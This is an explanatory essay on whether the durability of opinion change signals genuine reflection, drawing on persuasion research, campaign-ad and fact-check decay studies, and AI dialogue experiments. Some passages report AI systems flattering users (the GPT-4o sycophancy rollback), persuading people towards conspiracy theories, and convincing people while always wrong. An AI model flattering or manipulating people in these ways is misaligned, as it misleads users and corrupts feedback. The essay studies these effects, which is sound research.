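# Persistence and decay of opinion change as a marker of genuine reflection

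## What does it mean for a change of opinion to last, and what might that show?

People change their opinions after reading an article, sitting through a debate, or talking with a friend or a chatbot. Researchers in psychology and political science often ask the same people the same questions again weeks or months later to see how much of the change is left. A change that lasts could be taken as a sign that it came from real thought rather than a passing influence.

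Two results make it hard to treat lasting change as a sign of genuine reflection. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) describe about 500 American voters who spent a weekend on balanced briefings, moderated discussion and questions to experts. Their policy views changed but had largely moved back ten months later. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory chat with an AI model for 8.4 minutes on average. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth and had not measurably risen again two months later.

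If a lasting change of opinion is a sign of reflection, then eight minutes with an AI told to "very effectively persuade" produced more reflection than a weekend of hearing both sides. That may be true, but the voters went home from their weekend to a presidential campaign in which both parties fought over the same issues, and the two studies also differ in topic and length of follow-up. Interpreting the difference in durability requires knowing exactly what lasted and what else could have made it last.

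### Reflective change and unreflective influence

A change of opinion is reflective if it comes from the person's own weighing of reasons and the person would endorse it knowing how it came about. Unreflective influence changes an opinion in some other way, such as through pressure, repetition, a wish to seem consistent, or trust in the speaker.

Two people might leave the same conversation less supportive of a rent cap, both having moved from 70 to 50 on a 100-point scale. One heard an argument about housing supply, compared it with what she knew of her own city and found it sound. The other liked the speaker and wanted the conversation to end pleasantly. A survey taken that evening would show the same change for both. Real cases are even harder to distinguish, because people who follow an argument usually also trust the person making it a little, and one shift can have both causes.

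*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses a related idea, reflective endorsement, which is a person's support for a course of change as judged from their later standpoint. People can give that support to a change that no weighing of reasons produced, as contented converts often do, so the definition of reflective change has one part about the cause and another about the endorsement.

Persistence is how much of a change remains at a later date. Decay is how much an effect shrinks between the first measurement and a later one. Both describe what happens over time, whereas resistance is how well a changed opinion withstands a direct counterargument. An opinion can last a year because nobody challenges it, then change at the first objection. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue for conspiracy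 theories that people were unsure about. Belief rose, and a later correction reversed the rise. This finding is about resistance, and it doesn't show how long the belief would have lasted without a correction.

### How researchers measure persistence

Researchers first survey everyone to get a baseline. They then randomly assign people either to a treatment (the article, the weekend, the chat) or to a control group that gets nothing or something irrelevant. Everyone answers the same questions again immediately afterwards and in one or more later surveys, called follow-up waves. Because people were assigned at random, a later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce is the effect of the treatment.

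The control group has to stay in the study to the end. Some invented numbers show why. They give average support for a policy on a 100-point scale:

| | Baseline | Straight after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment group | 40 | 52 | 47 |
| Control group | 40 | 42 | 43 |
| Treatment effect | – | 10 | 4 |

The retention ratio is the treatment effect at follow-up divided by the effect measured immediately:

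retention ratio = 4 / 10 = 0.4

The control group drifted up by 3 points without the treatment, so that much of the change should not be credited to the treatment. Looking only at the treatment group, where a 12-point rise shrank to 7 points, would miss this and give a ratio of 0.58. Similarly, Fishkin and colleagues found that their voters' views still differed from the baseline after ten months, but the difference disappeared once they accounted for the change in the control group.

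*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. Measured immediately, the AI had an effect of 12.9 points and the humans 7.3. Five to ten months later, the effects were 1.9 and 0.4 points. Most of both effects had therefore gone, with retention ratios of about 0.15 for the AI and 0.05 for the humans.

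A ratio means little unless we know how long after the opinion change it was measured. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which also used British political questions, reports that 36% to 42% of an AI conversation's effect remained after one month. A ratio of 0.4 at one month is compatible with one of 0.15 at half a year or more, though the studies differ in too many ways to combine their results into a single curve.

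The share of an effect that survives is calculated by dividing one estimate by another, which can leave a very wide margin of error. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, a correction to an article on fact-checks in the 2020 US election, reports that the share surviving after more than two weeks was 0.34, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.76. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a complete fade to the survival of about three quarters of the effect.

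The last difficulty, and the one most relevant to reflection, is that the retention ratio describes a group. A ratio of 0.4 can arise because everyone kept 40% of their change, or because 40% of people kept all of it and the rest kept none. Whether someone reflected is a question about that person, and a group average does not show who changed for good.

### Why anyone wants a marker of reflection

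Organisers of deliberative events want to report what the public thinks after engaging with the competing arguments, but a critic can always reply that the participants were merely swayed by the mood of the group.

Developers who train AI systems on human judgments have a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate AI answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the AI to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that these people often have no preference for the model to learn. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many survey respondents gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. He concluded that these respondents had no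 attitude on the matter. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, a single rater scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Their list of the signs of a genuine preference includes stability over time, along with robustness to rewording, a link to actual choices and coherence with related attitudes. Some dataset builders already use stability as a filter. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They picked the same side 68% of the time, with more agreement where they had first called one answer much better (73.9%) than slightly better (58.6%). The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" judgments. This kind of retest checks whether a judgment is steady, which is slightly different from checking whether a change of opinion has lasted, but both are done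 in the hope that stability is a sign of a genuine view.

Immediate reactions have misled AI developers before. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) explains why OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its chatbot flattering. The company had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. *RLHS* (2025) compares a model trained on immediate feedback with one trained on ratings that evaluators gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the AI's advice. Training on immediate feedback produced higher satisfaction at first, but lower ratings in hindsight and less real benefit. Because the outcomes were simulated, the evaluators learned the consequences without having to wait, and this knowledge improved the training. Waiting therefore helps a rater mainly when it lets them learn the consequences.

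It is harder to tell whether someone's judgment has improved or they have only been persuaded, because either can change their mind. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people reasoning questions with known answers and let them discuss some of the questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When participants got no feedback on their accuracy, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive.

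Average accuracy can also be a misleading measure of judgment. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had people judge safety-related material with and without AI help. In one set-up, the AI divided the task into parts and filled in draft answers. Panels of three raters were right on 62.5% of items without help and 64.5% with it. With help, their accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the items the AI got right when working alone, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items it got wrong. This pattern would be expected if raters had mostly moved towards the AI's answers, although the comparison does not isolate the causal effect of the help.

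Researchers also cannot simply ask people how the conversation went. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. A second survey some weeks later is therefore an attractive test, because it is cheap and does not rely on people's accounts of their own thinking.

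### Durability as evidence

Whether the test works is a question about probabilities. Suppose a change has lasted to some agreed date. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that it was reflective:

odds after = odds before × P(lasts | reflective) / P(lasts | unreflective)

The evidence enters only through the fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, which compares how often reflective changes last with how often unreflective ones do. Even if reflective changes usually last, a researcher can't treat persistence as evidence of reflection without also knowing how often unreflective changes last.

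In a hypothetical set of 200 changes of opinion, 100 are reflective and 100 are not. If 60% of the reflective changes and 30% of the unreflective ones last, then 60 of the 90 lasting changes are reflective, so the probability that a lasting change is reflective is 0.67. If 50% of the unreflective changes last instead, 60 of the 110 lasting changes are reflective, and the probability drops to 0.55. That is barely above the initial 0.5, even though reflective changes last just as often as before.

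Fading is weak evidence that a change of opinion was not reflective. If 100 changes are reflective and 100 are not, and 60% of the reflective changes last compared with 30% of the others, then 110 changes fade and 40 of those are reflective. A change that fades therefore has a 0.36 probability of being reflective. If 50% of the unreflective changes last instead, the probability is 0.44.

The probability that a lasting change is reflective also depends on how common reflective changes are. If only one change in five is reflective, and 60% of reflective changes last compared with 30% of unreflective ones, a lasting change has a 0.33 probability of being reflective. If unreflective changes tend to last longer, durability is evidence against reflection. For example, if half of all changes are reflective, and 80% of unreflective changes last compared with 60% of reflective ones, the probability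 falls from 0.5 to 0.43. Unreflective changes could last longer wherever pressure or habit keeps an opinion in place.

The two rates also depend on when the follow-up takes place. After an hour, nearly every change is still there, whatever produced it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A follow-up is informative only if it comes late enough for one kind of change to have faded more than the other, which may never happen.

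Estimating the rates is difficult because a researcher would need a sample of changes already sorted into reflective and unreflective by some marker other than durability. The researcher would also need a way to distinguish real change in individuals from measurement error. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, counted the participants whose questionnaire scores rose by more than measurement error would normally explain. These participants made up 14.5% of the treatment group and 4.5% of the control group, whose conversation had been about something unrelated. If the control group is any guide, about three in ten of those counted as improved in the treatment group would have been counted anyway, and nobody can tell which ones.

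### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

The idea that durability marks reflection contains two separate claims. The first is that lasting is necessary for reflection, so a change that faded cannot have been reflective, which requires that 100% of reflective changes last. The second is that lasting is sufficient, so a change that lasted must have been reflective, which requires that no unreflective changes last. Both claims are false in the example with rates of 60% and 30%, but durability is still some evidence of reflection, and its strength depends on the likelihood ratio.

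People can reflect well and then forget, which is a problem for the claim that genuine reflection must produce lasting change. Fishkin and colleagues expected their voters to revert in whole or in part as memories faded and people returned to their usual company and news. They think this does not undermine the judgments the voters reached at the end of the weekend, when the issues were fresh. The defence is fair, though convenient for organisers whose results did not last. A person may also change back because she has met a better argument on the other side, in which case both changes came from reflection.

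Mahjabin and Baten come close to relying on the sufficiency claim. Their participants talked with an AI that explained intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be mistaken, and then asked them Socratic questions about it. Their scores on a humility questionnaire rose 0.187 points more than the control group's on a 7-point scale, and the gap was about the same two weeks later (a retention ratio of 1.02). Mahjabin and Baten had made persistence one of three criteria for a real change, and they describe the result as "consistent with engagement of cognitive processes beyond transient activation". It is, but it is equally consistent with participants having learned from the conversation that humble answers are the good ones, and remembering this for two weeks. Comparing them with a control group that discussed an unrelated topic can't distinguish between these explanations,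 even with a longer follow-up.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out a similar gap in their own proposal for raters. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developers meant something else, will give the same answers month after month and pass every retest. Her answers may well be sincere, but she is answering a different question from the one the developers asked.

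## Does careful thinking make a change of opinion last longer?

A lasting change of opinion is evidence of reflection only if reflective changes last more often than unreflective ones. The main reason to expect this comes from the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who set out in the 1970s to explain why some changes of opinion last and others fade. In the experiments they reviewed, changes seemed to last longer when people had thought about a message's content than when they had responded to something like the speaker's attractiveness.

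In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) turned this observation into a general theory. Elaboration is effortful thinking about the content of a message, in which people check its arguments against what they already know and draw their own conclusions. The theory describes when people elaborate and what happens to their opinions if they do or don't.

### Two routes to a new opinion

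Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want to hold correct opinions but can't examine every message they meet. Whether someone examines a message depends on their motivation and ability. They are more motivated if the topic affects them personally or if they generally enjoy thinking. Someone who is distracted, or who knows too little to follow the argument, can't examine the message however much they want to.

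A person with both motivation and ability takes what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. She might respond to a proposed tax reform by working out her own taxes under the new rules and listing the points for and against. If her thoughts are mostly favourable and she stores them in memory, her opinion of the reform improves. A person who lacks either motivation or ability takes the peripheral route. He might support the reform because he trusts the Treasury Secretary, a cue that lets him form an opinion without judging the arguments. If he finds no such cue, his opinion does not change. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most people fall somewhere between them.

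Researchers can distinguish the routes by varying the arguments and the author separately. Macmillan's textbook figure *Systematic and Heuristic Persuasion* summarises a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman. Students with a reason to analyse the message responded to the strength of its arguments, regardless of whether the author was a Princeton professor or a high school student. Students without such a reason responded to the author's status instead.

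The psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed a closely related theory, the heuristic-systematic model. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) presents it as an answer to whether people sometimes change their minds in ways that take less effort. People using systematic processing examine the arguments, while those using heuristic processing apply a rule learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right" or "people agree with people they like". These rules save effort but are less reliable, so Chaiken expected people to examine the arguments when a mistake would matter to them.

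### Why thought-through opinions should last

Petty and Cacioppo predict that central-route changes will last longer than peripheral ones, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better. Their main reason is that, to judge each new argument, a person has to recall what she already believes about the topic, compare the two and adjust. Doing this repeatedly strengthens the links between her beliefs and makes both the opinion and the support for it easier to recall. Someone following a cue may think about the topic only once, when he links it to the speaker's appeal.

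When a researcher calls weeks later, someone who thought carefully about the issue can reconstruct her opinion from the reasons she remembers. Even if she doesn't go back over them, the opinion comes to mind more easily. The reasons also help her answer an opponent. Petty and Cacioppo add confidence as a second possible cause. People who notice that they have thought hard about something may trust their conclusion more and be slower to abandon it.

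This second cause could operate without much thought. Lindenberger (2025), in *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?*, distinguishes objective measures of elaboration, which capture how much someone actually thought, from subjective measures, which capture how much they feel they thought. If confidence alone can preserve an opinion, people who only feel that they thought carefully may keep their new opinions too.

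The prediction applies only when comparing people who received the same message and changed their opinions by the same amount. Petty and Cacioppo accept that a cue can produce a lasting opinion if people encounter it often enough, which is one reason advertisers repeat themselves.

### What the persistence experiments found

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) reports one of the best-known early tests. Students read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should adopt a three-term year. The administrator gave two or six arguments, and had earlier praised or insulted undergraduates. To vary motivation, Chaiken told some students that they would later discuss the interview's topic and others that they would discuss a different one.

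About ten days later, an experimenter telephoned the students under the guise of a campus opinion survey. The data from 183 students gave these average changes on a 15-point scale, measured against students who had read about the other topic:

| Expected to discuss the topic | Administrator | Change straight after | Change after about ten days | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Likable | 2.48 | 2.78 | 1.12 |
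| Yes | Unlikable | 1.88 | 1.54 | 0.82 |
| No | Likable | 2.59 | 1.65 | 0.64 |
| No | Unlikable | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The only statistically significant fall was among students who did not expect a discussion and had read the likable administrator's message. This fits the theory, because these students were the most likely to have agreed because they liked the administrator. The students who expected a discussion spent longer reading and remembered more of the arguments (2.40 on average, against 1.98 for the others).

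The experiment supports the theory less strongly than the usual summary suggests. Students who expected a discussion, read six arguments and disliked the administrator should have had the most durable opinions, since they had plenty to think about and no liking to sway them. Their opinion change shrank from 3.28 to 2.15, a loss of about a third. Each of these smaller groups had only 20 to 26 students, so the loss could be due to chance, but so could some of the differences that favour the theory. The telephone survey used a 5-point scale, which Chaiken converted to 15 points, so the ratios are approximate.

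Another problem with the design is that the students who expected a discussion still had no reason to think it was cancelled when the telephone call came ten days later. In the meantime, they could have prepared for it, talked about it with friends or settled on a position to defend. Any of these could have preserved their opinions, whatever they did while reading.

Haugtvedt and Petty (1992), in *Personality and Persuasion*, avoided this problem by comparing people with different levels of need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Participants saw a television advertisement for a telephone answering machine. People with high and low scores initially changed their opinions by similar amounts, which made it fair to compare how long the change lasted. Two days later, more of the change remained among those with high scores. A second experiment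 tested resistance to an opposing message. Participants read a message about the safety of a food additive and then one that contradicted it, and the second message moved people with low scores more.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to enjoy thinking, however. People who enjoy it may also remember advertisements better, or may keep thinking about them for the next two days. *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, a field experiment in which need for cognition was related to the persistence of attitudes, has the same problem.

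Petty, Haugtvedt and Smith reviewed this research in *Elaboration as a Determinant of Attitude Strength* (1995) and concluded that opinions people form through more elaboration last longer, resist attack better and guide behaviour more. The direction of the findings is fairly consistent, but most studies measured opinions again after days or weeks, whereas Fishkin and colleagues surveyed their voters again after ten months. A difference at ten days may mean that elaborated opinions last, or only that they fade more slowly.

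### The replication dispute

The best-known challenge to this research concerns a different prediction, that people who enjoy thinking distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported this pattern in 1983. Another textbook figure, Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, shows their result for a proposed comprehensive exam. Students with a high need for cognition favoured the exam more after strong arguments than after weak ones, while argument strength made less difference to other students.

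Many Labs 3 (Ebersole et al., 2016), a project that tried to replicate ten psychological findings with about 3,400 people, did not reproduce this pattern. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) replied that the project's changes to the procedure, including shorter messages and a shorter questionnaire, should weaken the effect. They ran both versions and found the pattern only with their own version.

Ebersole and colleagues then tested the two versions again at nine sites with 1,219 people. They found the pattern with the procedure that Luttrell, Petty and Xu recommended, though the effect was much smaller. They could not confirm that this procedure worked better than the Many Labs 3 one. The pattern therefore seems to be real but small, and it is still unclear why Many Labs 3 failed to find it.

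All of these experiments measured opinions immediately after the message, so none tested persistence. The dispute matters to persistence only indirectly. Haugtvedt and Petty used need for cognition as a stand-in for how much people think about a message. If people with high scores are only slightly more sensitive to the quality of arguments, it is less clear that thinking more about the message made their opinions last longer.

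### Conversations with AI as a test

A conversation seems likely to make people think more carefully than a leaflet does, because they have to put their views into words and respond to objections. Researchers can use AI models to hold thousands of such conversations, giving the model the same instructions each time.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to argue against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) and school teaching (1,819). Some people read a single message, either generic or tailored to them. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the AI either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for change.

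Argyle and colleagues expected the conversations to be more persuasive than the generic message, but they did no better. Each approach generally moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points. Motivational interviewing often had the weakest effect. It gave people no new arguments and asked them to work from their own experience, which is closer to reflection than reading a case for the other side. People who reflect may find that they still hold their original opinion.

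The experiments had no follow-up, so they did not test the persistence claim. They would have been well suited to testing it, since Petty and Cacioppo's prediction is about people whose opinions have changed by equal amounts. Intuition is a poor substitute for a second survey. Hackenburg and colleagues expected the effects of their AI to fade faster than those of human persuaders, but did not find this.

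For the University of Waterloo master's thesis *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) had 632 Americans either spend about four minutes discussing legal kidney sales with GPT-3.5, which argued in favour, or write a paragraph explaining their own position. Sheen followed up with participants after one, seven and eighteen weeks. Writing the paragraph produced no measurable change, so setting out one's reasons was not enough to move opinions without a new argument to consider.

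The conversations moved opinions, and Sheen concludes from comparing participants with their own earlier answers that the change persisted for eighteen weeks. Among those who had talked to the AI and answered the last survey, average support on a 9-point scale rose from 3.95 at baseline to 4.27 at eighteen weeks. In the control group it went from 3.61 to 3.57. The change differed significantly between the groups immediately and at one week, but not at seven weeks (p = 0.20) or eighteen (p = 0.15). Sheen's tests also did not show that this difference had shrunk over time. The data are too imprecise to establish either persistence or decay. They also can't show that active thinking caused the change, because the study had no group that read the same arguments passively.

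A second experiment, with 867 participants and a newer model, measured memory of the conversation. After a week, people who described their memory as more vivid had changed their opinions slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), but how accurately they could recall an argument was unrelated to how much they had changed (−0.01). The first correlation accounts for only 1% to 2% of the variation, and changing one's mind might itself make a conversation memorable.

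Petty and Cacioppo's claim is about the thoughts people generate themselves, which may differ from the arguments they were given, so the result for accuracy may not count against the memory explanation. Asking participants what they had thought during the conversation would be a fairer test. The result is a bigger problem for treating durability as a sign of reflection, because it suggests that a person can keep a conclusion without being able to state the argument that led to it.

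The intellectual humility experiment by Mahjabin and Baten had the most elaborate conversation of the three. Over twelve minutes, participants explained intellectual humility in their own words, applied it to examples and then invented their own examples. Their gain in humility showed no detectable decay after 14 days, but the confidence interval includes a loss of about half the gain. Conversation length was unrelated to how much people changed.

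The six self-rating questions also closely matched what the AI was instructed to teach: awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, openness to opposing views and willingness to revise beliefs. This makes it more plausible that participants simply remembered which answers were considered good. Mahjabin and Baten acknowledge that their design does not isolate which part of the conversation mattered.

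### Thinking hard is not the same as reflecting

Even if elaboration makes opinions last, a lasting opinion need not come from reflection, because people can think hard without weighing the reasons fairly. Petty and Cacioppo themselves distinguish relatively objective elaboration from biased elaboration. A couple choosing a mortgage have little reason to prefer one bank over another, so they can compare the offers impartially. Parents wondering whether their children are delinquents may think far more about the question but produce mostly thoughts that favour the answer they want.

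Thinking can also strengthen a view someone already has. In *Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser describes how thinking about something changes people's beliefs about it to fit their initial feeling towards it. A person who slightly dislikes a new colleague and spends an evening thinking about him may come to see more faults in him without any new evidence.

Motives other than accuracy can also drive careful thinking. According to the encyclopedia entry *Heuristic systematic model of information processing*, Chaiken and colleagues expanded their theory in 1989 to include the motives to defend one's position and to make a good impression. Either can lead people to examine arguments closely. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes*, even list justifying behaviour that conflicts with one's attitudes as a central-route process. Someone who justifies her behaviour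 afterwards is elaborating, but the reasons she thinks up did not lead her to act.

Petty and Cacioppo define an argument just as broadly, as any information that bears on what a particular person considers important. They give the example of a cigarette advertisement with riders in a mountain landscape. A teenage smoker who cares about looking tough may think about the image at length and come away with a lasting preference for the brand. He has taken the central route, but he might not endorse the preference if he learned how he acquired it.

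In the memory explanation, recalling an argument, connecting it to other beliefs and repeating it will strengthen an opinion whether the person considered both sides or only one. In a hypothetical set of 100 lasting changes, 70 might come from elaboration, including 40 from one-sided thinking. The theory would correctly explain why most of the changes lasted, but at most 30 would be reflective.

A lasting opinion may not have begun with thought. Petty and Cacioppo point out that people who have voted for a candidate or bought a product have more reason to pay attention to what they later hear about their choice. A voter might choose a candidate for her pleasant manner, then follow the news about her closely, and a year later have a well-informed and durable opinion of her.

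## How quickly do the effects of ads, articles, fact-checks and canvassing fade?

Judging whether a change of opinion is unusually durable requires knowing how long such changes usually last. Political scientists have measured this for television ads, newspaper articles, fact-checks and doorstep conversations. Some of these take much more thought than others, so the results also give a rough first test of whether thoughtful changes last longer.

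### Television advertising

In January 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for re-election as governor of Texas let researchers randomise when its television and radio ads began and how often the television ads ran in 18 areas of the state (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*). The campaign spent about $2 million on the ads. Pollsters surveyed randomly selected voters every day without mentioning the ads.

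*The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports that Perry's standing was on average 4.73 percentage points higher in the weeks when the ads ran. The effect on opinion the following week was −0.17 points, indistinguishable from zero. The main ad showed sweeping landscapes and ordinary Texans while Perry talked about being proud of the state, so it gave viewers few arguments to think about.

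Weekly figures can't show how fast the effect disappeared within the week. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated the decline day by day. They matched interviews with about 12,000 people during the 2000 presidential campaign to records of the ads shown in each person's area over the previous 42 days. The ads were not randomised, so the estimates rely on statistical adjustment for party, region and week. As a check, they looked at the 7% of respondents who never watched television news and found no effect of the ads on them.

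They put the half-life of an ad's effect, the time it takes for half of it to disappear, at about four days. If the effect went on halving every four days, the share left after 42 days would be:

(1/2)^(42/4) ≈ 0.0007

That is less than a tenth of one per cent, but Hill and colleagues estimate that 5% to 10% remained. Most of the effect must therefore disappear in the first days, while a small remainder fades much more slowly. Their estimates of the half-life range from 2 to 11 days, depending on which curve they fit to the data.

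Ads in the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House had larger immediate effects and faded faster. With data from 3,002 respondents, Hill and colleagues estimate a half-life of one to two days and find no sign that any of the effect lasted. But few of these candidates advertised early, so the data were unlikely to show a lasting effect even if there was one.

Hill and colleagues explain the pattern by describing two ways people form opinions. Some people judge each message as it arrives and keep a running tally, which can outlast their memory of the message. Others form an opinion when asked, from whatever they remember. If most viewers form opinions the second way, most of an ad's effect should disappear as soon as they forget the ad.

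This fits the idea that effortful thinking makes opinions last, but it is weak evidence for it. Hill and colleagues did not measure how much anyone thought about the ads. They infer shallow processing partly from the speed of the decay, so using the decay to show that shallow processing makes opinions fade would be circular. They also cite a more direct test, an internet experiment by Dennis Chong and James Druckman on attitudes to urban growth. Strong arguments changed people's opinions, but most of the change had disappeared 21 days later, except among the few participants with the highest need for cognition.

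The running tally also helps explain why Sheen found no relation between how accurately people recalled an argument and how much their opinions had changed. A voter could weigh each argument carefully as she hears it, update her opinion and then forget the arguments.

Opinions that fade within days can still affect how people vote. Hill and colleagues analysed county election returns instead of survey answers and found that an ad shown the day before the 2000 election had about 28 times as much effect per viewing as the ads shown in the preceding six weeks. People voted on opinions that many of them would probably have lost by the following week.

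### Newspaper opinion pieces

Articles contain more argument than campaign ads, and their effects seem to last longer. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) studied 3,571 people from an online job marketplace, who read either one of five published opinion pieces or none. All five pieces argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat income tax or vouchers for veterans' health care. Participants typically spent two to four minutes reading.

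The later *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* puts the average immediate effect at 0.52 standard deviations and changes none of the paper's conclusions. A standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread, and 0.52 is a large effect for a few minutes' reading. About half the effect remained after ten days, and about half still remained after thirty. This surprised Coppock and colleagues, who had expected the decline to continue.

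They suggest that the immediate effect had two parts. Reading an article about waste at Amtrak, the national passenger railway, brings waste to mind, so people give it more weight when they answer questions a few minutes later. That part fades quickly, but people also learn facts and arguments from the article, and these stay with them. The explanation is plausible, though the experiment did not measure the two parts separately.

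Even if people remembered the information, they had read only one side, so the lasting effect does not show that they had compared it with opposing arguments.

Coppock and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other policy professionals, who presumably had more background knowledge for examining an argument. They changed their opinions less (0.28 standard deviations on average), and there is no clear sign that they kept a larger share of the change. The researchers followed up with this group only once, after ten days.

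### Fact-checks

A fact-check tries to correct a specific belief, so its effect might last once people have learned the answer. Alexander Coppock and several colleagues reported in 2023 on eight experiments they ran with a total of 17,629 people during the 2020 US election. They found that 66% of the immediate effect on beliefs remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks.

Both figures were wrong. The 2026 *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers the share after one week to 48.9%, which is still a detectable effect. It changes the figure for the later follow-up to the 34.3% mentioned earlier, which has a very wide margin of error, and withdraws the claim that an effect was still detectable then.

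The old percentages came from an earlier draft, and nobody had updated them when the analysis changed. A separate copying error in the code made some models for the longest follow-up use answers from the wrong survey. One result from these models appeared statistically significant, and it was the only support for the claim that effects lasted beyond two weeks.

The corrected average of 34.3% doesn't describe any of the individual topics particularly well. Coppock and his colleagues followed six fact-checks for more than two weeks, and five of them worked at first. Only one still had a detectable effect at the end, a correction about the claim that Donald Trump said "Good" to the separation of children, and its effect had barely shrunk. The other five had no detectable effect by then, and two of their estimates were in the wrong direction. With so few topics, the one lasting effect may be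 due to something special about that fact-check or to chance.

Fact-checks about COVID-19 had shorter-lived effects. Carey, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*, ran experiments in the United States, Great Britain and Canada. The false claims included that the Chinese government had created the virus as a bioweapon and, according to the University of Toronto's *False claims about COVID-19 must be repeatedly debunked, study finds* (2022), that a group funded by Bill Gates had patented it. Fact-checks immediately made people's beliefs more accurate. Dartmouth's *Fact Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions Need Boosters* (2022) reports that they worked best on the people most prone to misperceptions, including those who distrusted health institutions.

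Within weeks, the improvement was no longer measurable in the American and British follow-ups, even when people had seen fact-checks repeatedly. People may have believed the fact-checks for good reasons and then forgotten those reasons.

### A finding that was too stable

In a 2014 *Science* article that has since been retracted, Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters feel more warmly towards gay people, and that the change lasted for over a year. The article was the most impressive example of lasting persuasion until its retraction a few months later.

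David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two political scientists who admired the work, began planning to extend it. They noticed that far fewer people responded to their pilot survey than LaCour and Green had reported. When they contacted the survey firm they believed had done the original work, the firm said it had never heard of the project. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) describes what they then found in the data.

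One of the main questions was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. Answers to such questions are noisy, so a person might say 70 one month and 60 the next without having changed her mind. In the second of the article's two studies, however, the answers of voters who had not been visited correlated at 0.93 to 0.97 between surveys, where 1 is a perfect match.

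The small changes that did occur were also strange. If someone really becomes less warm towards a group between the first and second surveys, some of that change will usually show up in the third. In this dataset, once a voter's first answer was known, the second did not help predict the third. Many people chose exactly 50 in the first survey, a common answer on such scales, but hardly any did in later surveys. Broockman and colleagues could reproduce the pattern by taking answers from a 2012 national survey and adding random noise to create each follow-up.

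They did not consider any one of these irregularities conclusive, but the combination suggested that nobody had collected the data as described. Green asked *Science* to retract the article, which the journal did on 28 May 2015. PBS reported that LaCour denied the claims but said he could not prove his case because the original data no longer existed.

A lasting average effect is believable, but the case shows why near-perfect stability in every individual's answers is a reason to check the data. A conversation could raise a group's average warmth by five points for a year while individual answers still fluctuated.

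### Conversations on the doorstep

Broockman and Kalla then ran their own experiment in Miami, in which 56 canvassers spoke with voters about transgender people for about ten minutes. Canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. The 501 voters who came to the door had either this conversation or one about recycling. Three months later, the first group was still more accepting of transgender people than the recycling group.

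*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) tested a similar approach in three further experiments. In the first, canvassers reached 2,374 voters in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections. Some voters talked with canvassers about unauthorised immigrants, and both sides told personal stories, including one about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. Canvassers listened without criticising, then addressed common misconceptions and gave reasons for supporting immigrants. Other voters had a shorter conversation with the same arguments but no stories, and a control group briefly discussed something else.

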